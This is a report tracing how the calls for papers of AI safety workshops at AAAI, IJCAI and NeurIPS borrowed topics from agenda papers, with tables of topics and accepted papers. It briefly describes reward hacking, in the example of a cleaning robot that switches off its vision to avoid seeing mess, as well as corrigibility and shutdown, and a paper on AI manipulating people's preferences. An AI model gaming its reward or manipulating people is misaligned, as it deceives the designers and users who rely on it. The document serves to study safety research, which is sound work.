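# Machine learning safety workshops and the research agendas behind their calls for papers

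## What a conference workshop is and how its call for papers works

A machine learning safety workshop is a one- or two-day meeting where researchers present work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. It runs alongside a large AI conference but has its own organisers, speakers and call for papers, a public notice giving the topics, format and deadline for submissions. Since 2019 the organisers of several such workshops have taken their topics from agenda papers, which list and group a field's open problems and urge others to work on them. Two that recur are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021).

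The resemblance between a workshop's call for papers and a research agenda is easy to see. It is harder to tell whether researchers took up the problems because someone had listed them, and whether a workshop at a major conference made safety research respectable among academics who had no part in starting it. The answers depend largely on who selects the workshops, how hard it is to get a paper accepted, and what happens to the paper afterwards.

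Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and five of them matter for safety workshops:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, meets each December and is the largest in machine learning.
- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, meets each summer and covers much the same ground.
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, meets each spring; it is the youngest of the five and grew up around deep learning.
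- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, meets each winter and takes in the whole of AI, including planning and logic.
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, usually meets in summer; it is the oldest of the five and about as broad as AAAI.

### From proposal to programme

A group of researchers proposes a workshop by sending a short document to the conference's workshop chairs. NeurIPS (2022) allowed three pages on the workshop and two on the organisers for that year's meeting. Proposers had to name their speakers, estimate attendance and leave time for discussion. They also had to list the problems they wanted solved, explain why those problems mattered and say how a workshop would help.

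For its 2026 conference, IJCAI required workshop proposals to include the call for papers itself, with its list of topic areas. AAAI (2026) gives organisers one week after the decision on their proposal to submit the call. Organisers therefore mostly write the topic list before the workshop is approved. They write it both for researchers who might submit papers and for the chairs who might reject the proposal.

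Of the cases below, NeurIPS 2022 has the best-documented selection process. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported that the conference received 106 proposals and accepted 63. Of these, 48 were to meet in person on 2 and 3 December, and 15, including the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, were to meet online on 9 December. Reviewers assessed the proposals in writing, and the four chairs then decided by discussion, without simply adding up scores. The chairs also wanted a balance between research areas and between theory and application, so they would accept only one of several strong proposals on similar topics. Sedghi and colleagues acknowledged that reviews of workshop proposals are "perhaps more subjective" than reviews of papers.

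About three proposals in five were accepted, a much higher share than the big conferences accept now. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, and ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explained how ICML's two chairs chose 44 of 247 without outside reviewers. The chairs narrowed the proposals to about 70 that they would gladly have hosted, then made the last cuts partly on personal taste. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues (2025) told proposers in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* that the number of rooms limits how many workshops can be accepted.

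A slot therefore means that a handful of chairs found the subject timely and the organisers competent. At 2022 acceptance rates, that is some evidence of academic standing, but not much. It is no evidence of the papers' quality, because none had been submitted when the chairs decided. The subject alone no longer gives a proposal an edge either. ICML advised proposers for 2026 that "AI Safety" might interest many people but would probably not set their proposal apart.

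Organisers publish the call for papers after the conference's workshop chairs accept their proposal. At NeurIPS in 2022, proposers heard back on 5 July, the suggested deadline for papers was 22 September, and organisers had to notify authors by 20 October. The eleven weeks before the paper deadline were enough to write up results but hardly enough to begin and finish a project. Most submissions must therefore come from work that was already under way when the call appeared, and an agenda paper published a year earlier is a more plausible cause of that work than the call.

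Workshops also invite papers on topics that their calls do not list. In AAAI's 2022 programme, the organisers of SafeAI, one of the two safety workshops that date from 2019, asked for papers on topics including but "not limited to" those listed, and many other calls in the programme have a similar clause.

Who hears about a call depends a good deal on whom the organisers know. *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted* (McAllister and Gal, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends publicising the call on social media and mailing lists, and asking invited speakers to submit work from their own labs. It also suggests setting the deadline just after the main conference sends out its decisions, to attract rejected papers. For 2023 it suggested 29 September, a week after the main conference's decision date. Papers that arrive this way were written for the main conference, so they can match a call's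 topics perfectly without having been written in response to it.

Workshop review is light, so acceptance means that a paper was on topic and not obviously bad. McAllister and Gal treat review as optional and describe workshops where reviewers check little more than fit and correctness. Organisers who want fuller reviews aim for three per paper. McAllister and Gal suggest that these organisers might still disregard a vote to reject based only on weak experiments if the idea is new and on topic. Workshops generally accept between 50 and 90 per cent of submissions. SafeAI in 2022 promised two or three reviewers for each paper and let them see the authors' names unless the authors chose to withhold them. The NeurIPS (2026) main track, by contrast, hides authors and reviewers from each other and allows nine pages of content.

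NeurIPS has tightened its rules on workshop organisers' conflicts of interest. In 2022 it barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops and asked that, at a minimum, no organiser assess a paper from their own institution. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) now forbids organisers, and people close to them such as their doctoral students, to submit papers to the organisers' own workshops. The 2022 conflict rules had no such ban, so a list of accepted papers from that year may include work by organisers or their close associates, which matters most where the organisers also wrote the agenda.

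At a workshop, most accepted papers appear as posters and a few as short talks, and invited speakers and panels fill the rest of the programme. At NeurIPS in 2022, in-person workshops ran for seven to nine hours and online ones were limited to seven. AAAI plans for small workshops of roughly 25 to 65 participants. At SafeAI in 2022, authors gave short pitches and then joined a shared panel, with a discussant for the papers.

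### Archival and non-archival papers

An archival workshop publishes its accepted papers in formal proceedings, so each paper counts as a publication. A non-archival workshop has no proceedings. Its papers may still be open to read on the workshop's website or on OpenReview, the platform that most machine learning conferences use for submissions, but other conferences and journals treat them as unpublished.

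The difference matters to authors because many conferences and journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. A researcher who puts a promising early result into an archival workshop may lose the chance to publish the full version in a venue that hiring committees value more. According to McAllister and Gal, some computer vision conferences treat a reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as a prior publication, so they advise organisers to accept short papers. Authors therefore usually present preliminary results at a non-archival workshop, collect comments, and send a longer version to a main conference. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICML 2026, lets authors submit the same paper elsewhere at the same time. Workshops may also turn away published work, and in 2022 NeurIPS told organisers to exclude papers already published at machine learning conferences.

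Policy on workshop proceedings varies by conference and has changed over time. NeurIPS does not publish them. When McAllister and Gal wrote, organisers could arrange their own, but Zamzmi and colleagues now say that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. AAAI no longer issues technical reports from its workshops, but organisers may publish elsewhere. A common outlet is CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series.

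Whether a workshop is archival affects how safety papers are counted. An archival workshop publishes a fixed volume, while a non-archival one leaves a list of titles on a conference website. A paper on that list may appear at a main conference a year later, in a longer version with a different title. Someone counting papers can count it once or twice, but totals from different workshops are comparable only if they follow the same rule.

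### Why organisers borrow an agenda

An agenda paper helps workshop organizers write a topic list quickly because its headings already divide up the field. It also supplies a vocabulary, so an author who knows the phrase "reward hacking" (a system earning its reward in a way its designers did not intend) can easily tell whether a paper belongs. NeurIPS asks workshop proposals to explain which problems the organizers hope to see solved and why those problems are important, and an agenda paper already makes that argument. The proposal is limited to three pages but references are unlimited, so organizers can cite an agenda paper without using much space. The conferences do not tell organizers to use agenda papers in these ways, but their rules encourage it.

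A workshop proposal that borrows a general safety agenda risks being too broad, because such an agenda is meant to cover all of machine learning safety. In their 2022 guidance, the NeurIPS chairs complained that many proposals were too broad and only a few too narrow. ICML's advice for 2026 also favors narrower topics. Its example of a good topic is uncertainty representation under distribution shifts, meaning how a model should express uncertainty when its data no longer resemble its training data. A proposal that adopted a general safety agenda whole would probably do worse now than one did in 2022.

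Sometimes a workshop's organisers also wrote the research agenda behind its call for papers. The call then repeats their own categories, so it is very weak evidence that anyone else had adopted them.

### Three degrees of mirroring

A call mirrors an agenda most closely when it uses the same headings. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2022 safety workshop grouped their topics under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the four categories of *Unsolved Problems*. Two groups would be unlikely to choose the same four independently, so the match is good evidence that the organisers took them from the paper.

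Some calls mirror an agenda more loosely, by including its problem names in a longer list of topics. SafeAI's 2022 call has eighteen topics. The names it shares with *Concrete Problems* include "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when checking all of its work is impractical. The call also lists liability, certification standards and safety education, which have other origins. Part of the list is probably borrowed, though perhaps indirectly. By 2022 these phrases had been in use for years, and an organiser could have learned them without reading the paper.

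The weakest kind of resemblance is a shared subject described in different words. The organisers of a 2022 AAAI workshop on adversarial machine learning wanted papers on attacks against models and ways to withstand them. *Unsolved Problems* classes such work as robustness, by which it means models' resilience to adversaries and unusual situations. NeurIPS 2022 likewise had workshops on distribution shifts, on robustness in sequence modelling, and on deploying and monitoring machine learning systems. The last of these took place on the same day as the safety workshop. Such overlap is not evidence of borrowing, because people worked on these subjects long before anyone classed them as safety research.

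Workshops like these also help to estimate the baseline share, which is the expected proportion of papers in a category if the agenda had never been written. If a safety workshop accepts many robustness papers, the number means little without knowing how many robustness papers were circulating anyway.

The dates below also limit which agendas could have influenced which calls for papers. *Concrete Problems* had been out for about three years when SafeAI and AISafety, a sister workshop at IJCAI, first met. *Unsolved Problems* had been out for less than nine months when workshop proposals for NeurIPS 2022 were due.

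| Date | Agenda paper or workshop | Type and venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Agenda paper |
| 2019 | SafeAI, first edition | Workshop at AAAI |
| 2019 | AISafety, first edition | Workshop at IJCAI |
| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Agenda paper |
| 28 February to 1 March 2022 | SafeAI 2022 | Workshop at AAAI, within the conference's two workshop days |
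| 2022 | AISafety 2022 | Workshop at IJCAI |
| 9 December 2022 | Workshop on Machine Learning Safety | Workshop at NeurIPS, online |

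## Where the SafeAI and AISafety topic lists came from

SafeAI, held at AAAI in winter, and AISafety, held at IJCAI in summer, are close to being one workshop. SafeAI's organisers described AISafety as a "sister" workshop in their 2020 call. In 2022 all eight AISafety organisers also sat on SafeAI's nine-person committee.

The committees draw on two communities. Huáscar Espinoza, then at the French research institute CEA LIST, John McDermid of the University of York and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin represent safety engineering, the discipline of showing that an aircraft, a train or a medical device is safe enough to use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute come from organisations that study existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.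 CSER co-organised the first SafeAI. Its *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) explains that it did so because such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give good safety research a place to be published. CSER also sponsored AISafety in 2019.

The organisers of SafeAI and AISafety wanted to bring together AI research and safety engineering, along with ethics and law. SafeAI's organisers wrote in the call for their first meeting that safety should be a design principle, not an option. AISafety's organisers added that traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that fail for machines that learn and act with growing autonomy. At the opening of SafeAI's second meeting, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues told the audience that the field had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful (*The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2020). They warned that with so many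 perspectives present, every paper had probably missed something important, and asked people to be forgiving of each other.

A topic list for that audience had to be broad. The 2022 lists cover topics from liability law to artificial general intelligence, and only some of those topics resemble items in any research agenda.

### The five concrete problems

The agenda they most resemble came out in June 2016 from six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

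- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer rewarded one task and so implied that nothing else in the office mattered.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. People could tell it what belongs to whom, but it can't ask them about every object.
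- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking begin with a wrong objective function, the formula the system tries to maximise. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern systems that have the right objective but poor training data or a model too simple for the job.

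The paper suggests approaches to each problem, most of them unfinished. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot for the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world, $s_i$, and the initial state, $s_0$. But that robot would resist every change, including those that other people make. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's plan with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but not when the robot is carrying a heavy box and would drop it by doing nothing.

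A third idea is to penalise "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about its future surroundings. But the penalty would be too small for a button that cuts power to a million homes, which counts as a single bit because it can only be on or off. A research project could try to fix any one of these ideas.

The framing also suited engineers. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and noted that such accidents occur in almost every engineering discipline. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left these out as separate problems. None of the six authors appears among the organisers or steering committees named in the SafeAI and AISafety calls, so any borrowing from the paper was by outsiders.

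### The 2022 lists, line by line

The 2022 calls for SafeAI and AISafety each list eighteen topics, and seventeen are the same apart from trivial wording. The remaining topic is "Effect of uncertainty in AI safety" in SafeAI's call and "Explainable AI and interpretable AI" in AISafety's. The table lists all nineteen topics in shortened form with the likely source of each, and marks those already in the 2018 call of WAISE, an engineering workshop.

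| Topic in the 2022 calls | In WAISE's 2018 call? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in system architectures | Yes | Safety engineering |
| Continuous verification and validation; predictability | Yes, as two topics | Safety engineering |
| Runtime monitoring and adaptation | Yes | Safety engineering |
| Accountability, responsibility and liability | Yes | Law and ethics |
| Effect of uncertainty (SafeAI only) | Yes | Unclear: both engineers and AI researchers use the term |
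| Explainable and interpretable AI (AISafety only) | No | General AI research |
| Avoiding negative side effects | Yes | *Concrete Problems* |
| Oversight: corrigibility and interruptibility | No | Earlier alignment writing |
| Loss of values and catastrophic forgetting | Yes | Neural network research; "loss of values" perhaps WAISE's own |
| Confidence, self-esteem and distributional shift | Yes | *Concrete Problems*; "self-esteem" perhaps WAISE's own |
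| Safety of artificial general intelligence; role of generality | No | Writing on general AI |
| Reward hacking and training corruption | Yes | *Concrete Problems* |
| Self-explanation, self-criticism and transparency | Yes | General AI research, in WAISE's wording |
| Human-machine interaction safety | Yes | Safety engineering |
| Safety standards and certification | Yes | Safety engineering |
| Human-in-the-loop and scalable oversight | Yes | *Concrete Problems* |
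| Evaluation platforms | No | Unclear, perhaps AI benchmarking |
| Safety education and awareness | Yes | Unclear |
| Experiences in safety-critical systems | Yes | Safety engineering |

SafeAI's list includes four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems*, almost by name, and omits safe exploration. The four appear sixth, ninth, eleventh and fifteenth, and the list neither connects them nor uses the paper's three-part grouping. So if the organisers took anything from the paper, it was only the vocabulary.

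The terms "side effects", "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are stronger evidence that the organisers drew on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" than "distributional shift" is. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that distributional shift already had a sizeable literature in 2016, so an organiser could have picked up the term almost anywhere in machine learning. It reports much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and somewhat less on scalable oversight.

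The engineering topics are unrelated to *Concrete Problems*, and safety engineers would have listed them without it. Verification and validation, for example, means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification describes what users need. Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it operates, and certification means persuading an independent body that the system meets a standard.

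### The parent list from 2018

Espinoza had helped organise the first WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. It met in Sweden in September 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. Alexander (2018) sent *Call for Papers – First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* to a safety engineers' mailing list on 26 March 2018. The call has 29 topics, and fifteen of SafeAI's eighteen come from it, several word for word.

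SafeAI's organisers almost certainly reworked the WAISE list, although they did not credit WAISE in their calls and none of them has confirmed it. Two groups are very unlikely to have come up with "Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem" independently, and Espinoza sat on both committees. The dates also fit, since Gleirscher (2018), in *CfP*, forwarded SafeAI's first call on 24 October 2018, seven months after Alexander's message to the same mailing list.

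The 2018 WAISE list named all five concrete problems, including the missing one, safe exploration, which was in the topic "Simulation for safe exploration and training". SafeAI's organisers dropped that topic and twelve others when they shortened the list. The others included weaponisation, algorithmic bias, the trolley problem and two topics on aligning a system's values and goals with those of people. As a result, the word "alignment" doesn't appear in the SafeAI or AISafety topics.

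WAISE then dropped a different one of the five, scalable oversight. Its 2019 call and its 2022 *Call for Contributions* both omit that topic but keep safe exploration. Each group probably shortened a long list for its own reasons and happened to cut a borrowed phrase. Someone who read only the later calls would count four matches in each and might conclude instead that both groups had been selective about the agenda.

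WAISE's topic list includes all five problem names from *Concrete Problems*, which had appeared 21 months earlier. This is strong evidence that the five topics came from the paper. "Avoiding negative side effects" comes first in both, with identical wording. The list also uses "scalable oversight", the name in the body of the paper, rather than "scalable supervision", the name in the abstract.

The WAISE call cites no papers, so its resemblance to the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is not documented borrowing. The organisers could have learned the terms from colleagues, since the steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent writer on value alignment, and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tests three of the list's five definitions against real cases and describes the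 list as a "commonly cited taxonomy". Such common use is a reason for caution in tracing later calls to the original paper by their terms, though it matters less for a call from early 2018.

### Self-esteem, loss of values and the topics SafeAI added

Several WAISE topics pair a human-sounding phrase with a technical problem. "Loss of values" is paired with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, and presumably refers to a system forgetting values it had learned. "Self-esteem" is paired with confidence and distributional shift, and probably means how much confidence a system assigns to its outputs when its inputs are unfamiliar. Both interpretations are guesses, because the organisers of WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety never defined either phrase in their calls.

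The evidence suggests that the author was not José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, although he is an obvious candidate. He has helped to organise both SafeAI and AISafety since 2019 and writes about measuring machine intelligence, but both phrases were in the WAISE call of March 2018, and he was not on that workshop's organising or steering committee.

The phrases don't appear in his own work on the subject either. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers dozens of properties that might make a system more or less safe, but uses neither phrase. The closest it comes to "self-esteem" is a passage on self-models, about the risk that a system's picture of itself might not match reality. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues also cited a blog post of 1 November 2018, so they finished the paper after SafeAI's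 call was already in circulation. The four WAISE organisers, Espinoza, Alexander, Orlando Avila-García and Andreas Theodorou, are therefore the most likely to have written the phrases.

Hernández-Orallo's influence is easier to see in the three topics that SafeAI's organisers added to what they took from WAISE. One was corrigibility and interruptibility. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, explained interruptibility as an operator's ability to halt a system, and corrigibility as the ability to modify it or update its goals. It cited a 2015 paper by Soares and others for the case of a system that cooperates with its own shutdown. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned shutdown only in passing, when discussing side effects, so this topic probably reached SafeAI separately, from alignment writing.

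The other additions were the safety of artificial general intelligence and "evaluation platforms". Both are close to Hernández-Orallo's research, as is a question SafeAI's organisers asked in the same call, about how "metrics of capability and generality" affect safety. Espinoza was the only WAISE organiser on the first SafeAI committee. The other four members were Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Castillo-Effen and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool. These four probably brought the new topics, though it is unknown who proposed which.

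*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* documents one link that the calls leave open. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* as landmark research and quoted from it, so at least two of SafeAI's founders knew the paper at first hand. They also complained that Amodei and colleagues had concentrated on reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples, and had assumed that similar issues would arise in other kinds of AI. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted researchers to check that assumption.

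### The AI Safety Landscape

While the topic list did not change, the organisers tried to build a proper map of the field. They devoted the second day of AISafety 2019, in Macao, to what they called the AI Safety Landscape, with invited talks on each part of the proposed map and panels to debate it. Authors could also submit position papers of two to four pages. A second meeting followed at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI.

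Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) write in *AI Safety Landscape* that engineers and AI researchers used different words for similar things. The organisers hoped for agreement on terms and on a simple set of top-level categories. They first planned a series of workshop reports, which might later grow into a formal body of knowledge. By the second meeting they were discussing an interactive online guide with separate entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public.

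They listed three existing efforts to coordinate with: a research map from the Future of Life Institute, Mallah's employer; a body of knowledge from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme; and a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that divides safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Concrete Problems* is not on the list, which may mean little because the paper had no continuing project behind it. Still, together with the topic list, the omission suggests that the organisers treated the paper as a source of problem names rather than a plan of the whole field.

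Participants at the second meeting found it hard to agree. They asked whether they could build on existing taxonomies or would have to start from scratch. Going through a draft set of categories, they noticed that policy and governance were missing, wondered whether ethics needed its own category, and couldn't settle whether runtime monitoring belonged under architecture. They also debated whether to include artificial general intelligence. Some of its safety problems, such as value alignment, have counterparts in present systems, but others would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, and studying those seemed less useful to engineers and regulators in the near term. SafeAI's call had listed artificial general intelligence since 2018 without any of this discussion, since a topic list only has to attract papers and doesn't need to classify the whole field.

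By the end of the February meeting, individuals at more than a dozen organisations had offered to help, and the plan was to publish a specification within a couple of months. AISafety's organisers again invited Landscape papers for 2020, but the calls for 2022 no longer mention the project.

### After September 2021

SafeAI's topic lists for 2019, 2020 and 2022 are identical, and so are AISafety's for 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which came out in September 2021, changed neither list. Papers for SafeAI 2022 were due that November, so its organisers had little time to react, but AISafety's organisers had until the spring of 2022, and then another year before the 2023 workshop. WAISE's organisers had "runtime monitoring" on their list more than three years before *Unsolved Problems* included monitoring as a category, so the topic did not originate with that paper.

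The topics stayed in the calls even as the organisers edited other parts and the committee changed. For 2022, SafeAI's organisers reworded their statement of scope but kept its main points. At some point after the 2020 call, AISafety's organisers removed a question about whether engineers should build "bounded morality" into systems. By 2023, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and other early organisers had moved to a steering committee, and Theodorou, one of the four who organised WAISE in 2018, had joined the organisers.

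The organisers did not update the list to reflect even their own work, so the absence of *Unsolved Problems* is not evidence that they considered that paper and rejected it. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) found the existing groupings of safety issues too coarse. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, they collected terms from surveys, blogs and events and sorted them into 22 categories. These cover all five concrete problems, though sometimes under other names. For example, safe exploration shares a category with side effects, and distributional shift falls under "problem shift". The categories do not include "self-esteem" or "loss of values". Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, were organising SafeAI at the time, but none of the new categories were added to the calls.

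The organisers most likely reused the list because it worked well enough. In their calls for 2020, 2022 and 2023 they said that papers on other topics were welcome, so an outdated list need not have turned anyone away. In 2023, for example, authors could submit work on language models even though the list didn't mention them. A change in the listed topics can't explain any shift in the mix of papers at SafeAI or AISafety between 2019 and 2023.

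## What SafeAI and AISafety published

The organisers of SafeAI and AISafety asked for the same things year after year, so any change would appear in the papers. Both series publish one volume per meeting through CEUR Workshop Proceedings. The editors of several volumes report the numbers of submissions and acceptances in a preface.

A proceedings volume may omit some of the papers a workshop accepted. Under SafeAI's 2022 call, authors could keep an accepted paper out of the proceedings. The table therefore counts acceptances where the editors report them.

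The SafeAI figures for 2021 come from *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021), and those for 2023 come from *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The AISafety 2024 figures come from *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). SafeAI's organisers gave the 2020 figures in their summary of that meeting, and CSER reported 22 papers at the first SafeAI workshop. The 2022 number counts the contributed talks and posters in SafeAI's *Program*. The only session title for AISafety 2021 comes from *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* on dblp, a free index of computer science papers. Dashes mark missing entries, which the organisers may well have published.

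| Workshop | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | — | 22 presented | — | Safe planning and operation of autonomous systems; new paradigms in AI and AGI safety; automated driving; safety-related requirements and characteristics; adversarial machine learning |
| SafeAI 2020 | 45 | 30 (13 full papers, 2 talks, 15 posters) | 67% | Adversarial machine learning; assurance cases; AI Safety Landscape; fairness and bias; uncertainty and safe AI |
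| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 25 (13 full papers, 1 talk, 11 posters) | 57% | Dynamic safety and anomaly assessment; assurance of AI-based systems; adversarial machine learning and trustworthiness; safe autonomous agents |
| SafeAI 2022 | — | 28 (16 talks, 12 posters) | — | Bias, fairness and value alignment; interpretability and accountability; robustness and uncertainty; safe reinforcement learning; testing and assessment |
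| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 28 (17 full papers, 11 posters) | 58% | Explainability, accuracy and policy alignment; safety assessment; assurance cases and datasets; robustness and attack detection; failure causes, assurance and verification; adversarial learning; deep reinforcement learning; out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty; assessment methods |
| AISafety 2019 | — | — | — | Safe learning; reinforcement learning safety; autonomous vehicles; value alignment, ethics and bias |
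| AISafety 2020 | — | — | — | Adversarial machine learning; AI Safety Landscape; safe and value-aligned learning in decision making; neural network testing and runtime monitoring |
| AISafety 2021 | — | — | — | Trustworthiness of knowledge-based AI; others missing |
| AISafety 2022 | — | — | — | — |
| AISafety-SafeRL 2023 | — | 9 published | — | Out-of-distribution and "unknown unknowns" detection; adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning; governance and policy/value alignment; safe reinforcement learning; trustworthiness, explainability and testing |
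| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 full papers | 72% | Validation methods; adversarial learning, security and privacy; safety of generative AI; resilience to noise and soft errors |

SafeAI hardly grew. In the three years with known figures, it received 45, 44 and 48 submissions and accepted between 25 and 30 each year. Its overall acceptance rate was therefore 57 to 67 per cent, in the lower half of the range that McAllister and Gal give for workshops. The editors also quote a full-paper acceptance rate, which was 29.5 per cent in 2021 and 35 per cent in 2023. The overall rate is fairer because the full-paper rate treats submissions accepted as posters as rejections, and in 2021 the editors printed most of the posters as short papers.

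AISafety was much smaller than SafeAI by the end. SafeAI accepted 28 papers in February 2023, and the joint AISafety volume from that August has nine. The two workshops had nearly the same topic list and many of the same organisers, so topics and organisers can't explain the gap. The August meeting was in Macao, and travel may have put some people off, but that is a guess.

AISafety's organisers used "value alignment" or "value-aligned" in session titles in both CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) and CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (2020), although "alignment" is not on the topic list. Their 2023 session "AI Governance and Policy/Value Alignment" had one published paper, on "alignment with the EU AI Act", meaning compliance with a law. Artificial general intelligence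 (AGI) appears in one known session title, in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019).

Adversarial machine learning had its own session at SafeAI in 2019, at SafeAI in 2020 (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*, 2020) and at AISafety 2020, though it is not on the topic list either. Later organisers kept returning to it.

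### SafeAI 2022, topic by topic

SafeAI 2022 is worth examining closely because its call and full programme both survive. AAAI moved it online, and it ran over two days. It had 28 contributions, not counting the keynotes, invited talks and two special sessions.

The organisers did not assign papers to the topics in their call, so the matching below is this report's own. It uses titles only. A title is a clear match if it names the topic's subject, either in the call's words or in a close technical equivalent:

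- testing, assessment and assurance count as verification and validation;
- out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data) counts as distributional shift;
- "interpretable" and "comprehensible" count as transparency;
- legal culpability counts as liability.

One title can match two topics. The last column has titles that a more generous reader might add.

| Topic in the 2022 call | Clear matches | Possible additions |
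|---|---|---|
| Safety in system architectures | 0 | Combining data-driven and knowledge-based AI |
| Verification and validation; predictability | 3: assessing black-box agents; adaptive stress testing; assurance cases | Effects of model compression |
| Runtime monitoring and adaptation | 1: assurance cases with runtime measures | Latent shielding; anomaly prediction |
| Accountability, responsibility and liability | 1: culpability for side effects | None |
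| Effect of uncertainty | 2: decision-tree estimates; maximum likelihood estimates | None |
| Avoiding negative side effects | 1: culpability for side effects | None |
| Oversight: corrigibility and interruptibility | 0 | Human intervention during exploration |
| Loss of values and catastrophic forgetting | 0 | None |
| Confidence, self-esteem and distributional shift | 1: out-of-distribution detection by clustering | The two uncertainty papers |
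| Safety of AGI; role of generality | 0 | None |
| Reward hacking and training corruption | 0 | Preference manipulation |
| Self-explanation, self-criticism and transparency | 2: interpretable tree policies; comprehensible constraints | Grey-box driver model; importance of latent features |
| Human-machine interaction safety | 0 | Grey-box driver model; preference manipulation |
| Safety standards and certification | 0 | Assurance cases |
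| Human-in-the-loop and scalable oversight | 1: human-in-the-loop exploration | None |
| Evaluation platforms | 0 | None |
| Safety education and awareness | 0 | None |
| Experiences in safety-critical systems | 2: combining data-driven and knowledge-based AI; comparing two kinds of vision network | Grey-box driver model |

Twelve of the 28 titles clearly match a topic, and five more could match on a generous reading. Nine of the eighteen topics have no clear match. The other eleven titles match no topic. They include two papers on bias and fairness, two on adversarial inputs, three on reinforcement learning, one on watermarking neural networks and one on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

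None of the titles clearly matches corrigibility, reward hacking or artificial general intelligence, the topics closest to alignment writing. The nearest is a paper by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin on AI systems that manipulate people's behaviour and preferences. Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen had a poster on existential risk, but its title, "Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor", shows that it was not about general AI. According to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, the poster is one of four contributions missing from the proceedings, which therefore contain no title on existential risk.

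The engineering topics were slightly better represented, with three titles on testing, assessment or assurance and one on out-of-distribution detection. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Michael Klaes and colleagues presented a framework for making such arguments with numerical safety targets. Theirs is another of the four contributions missing from the volume, which suggests that engineering researchers also had reasons to leave their papers out.

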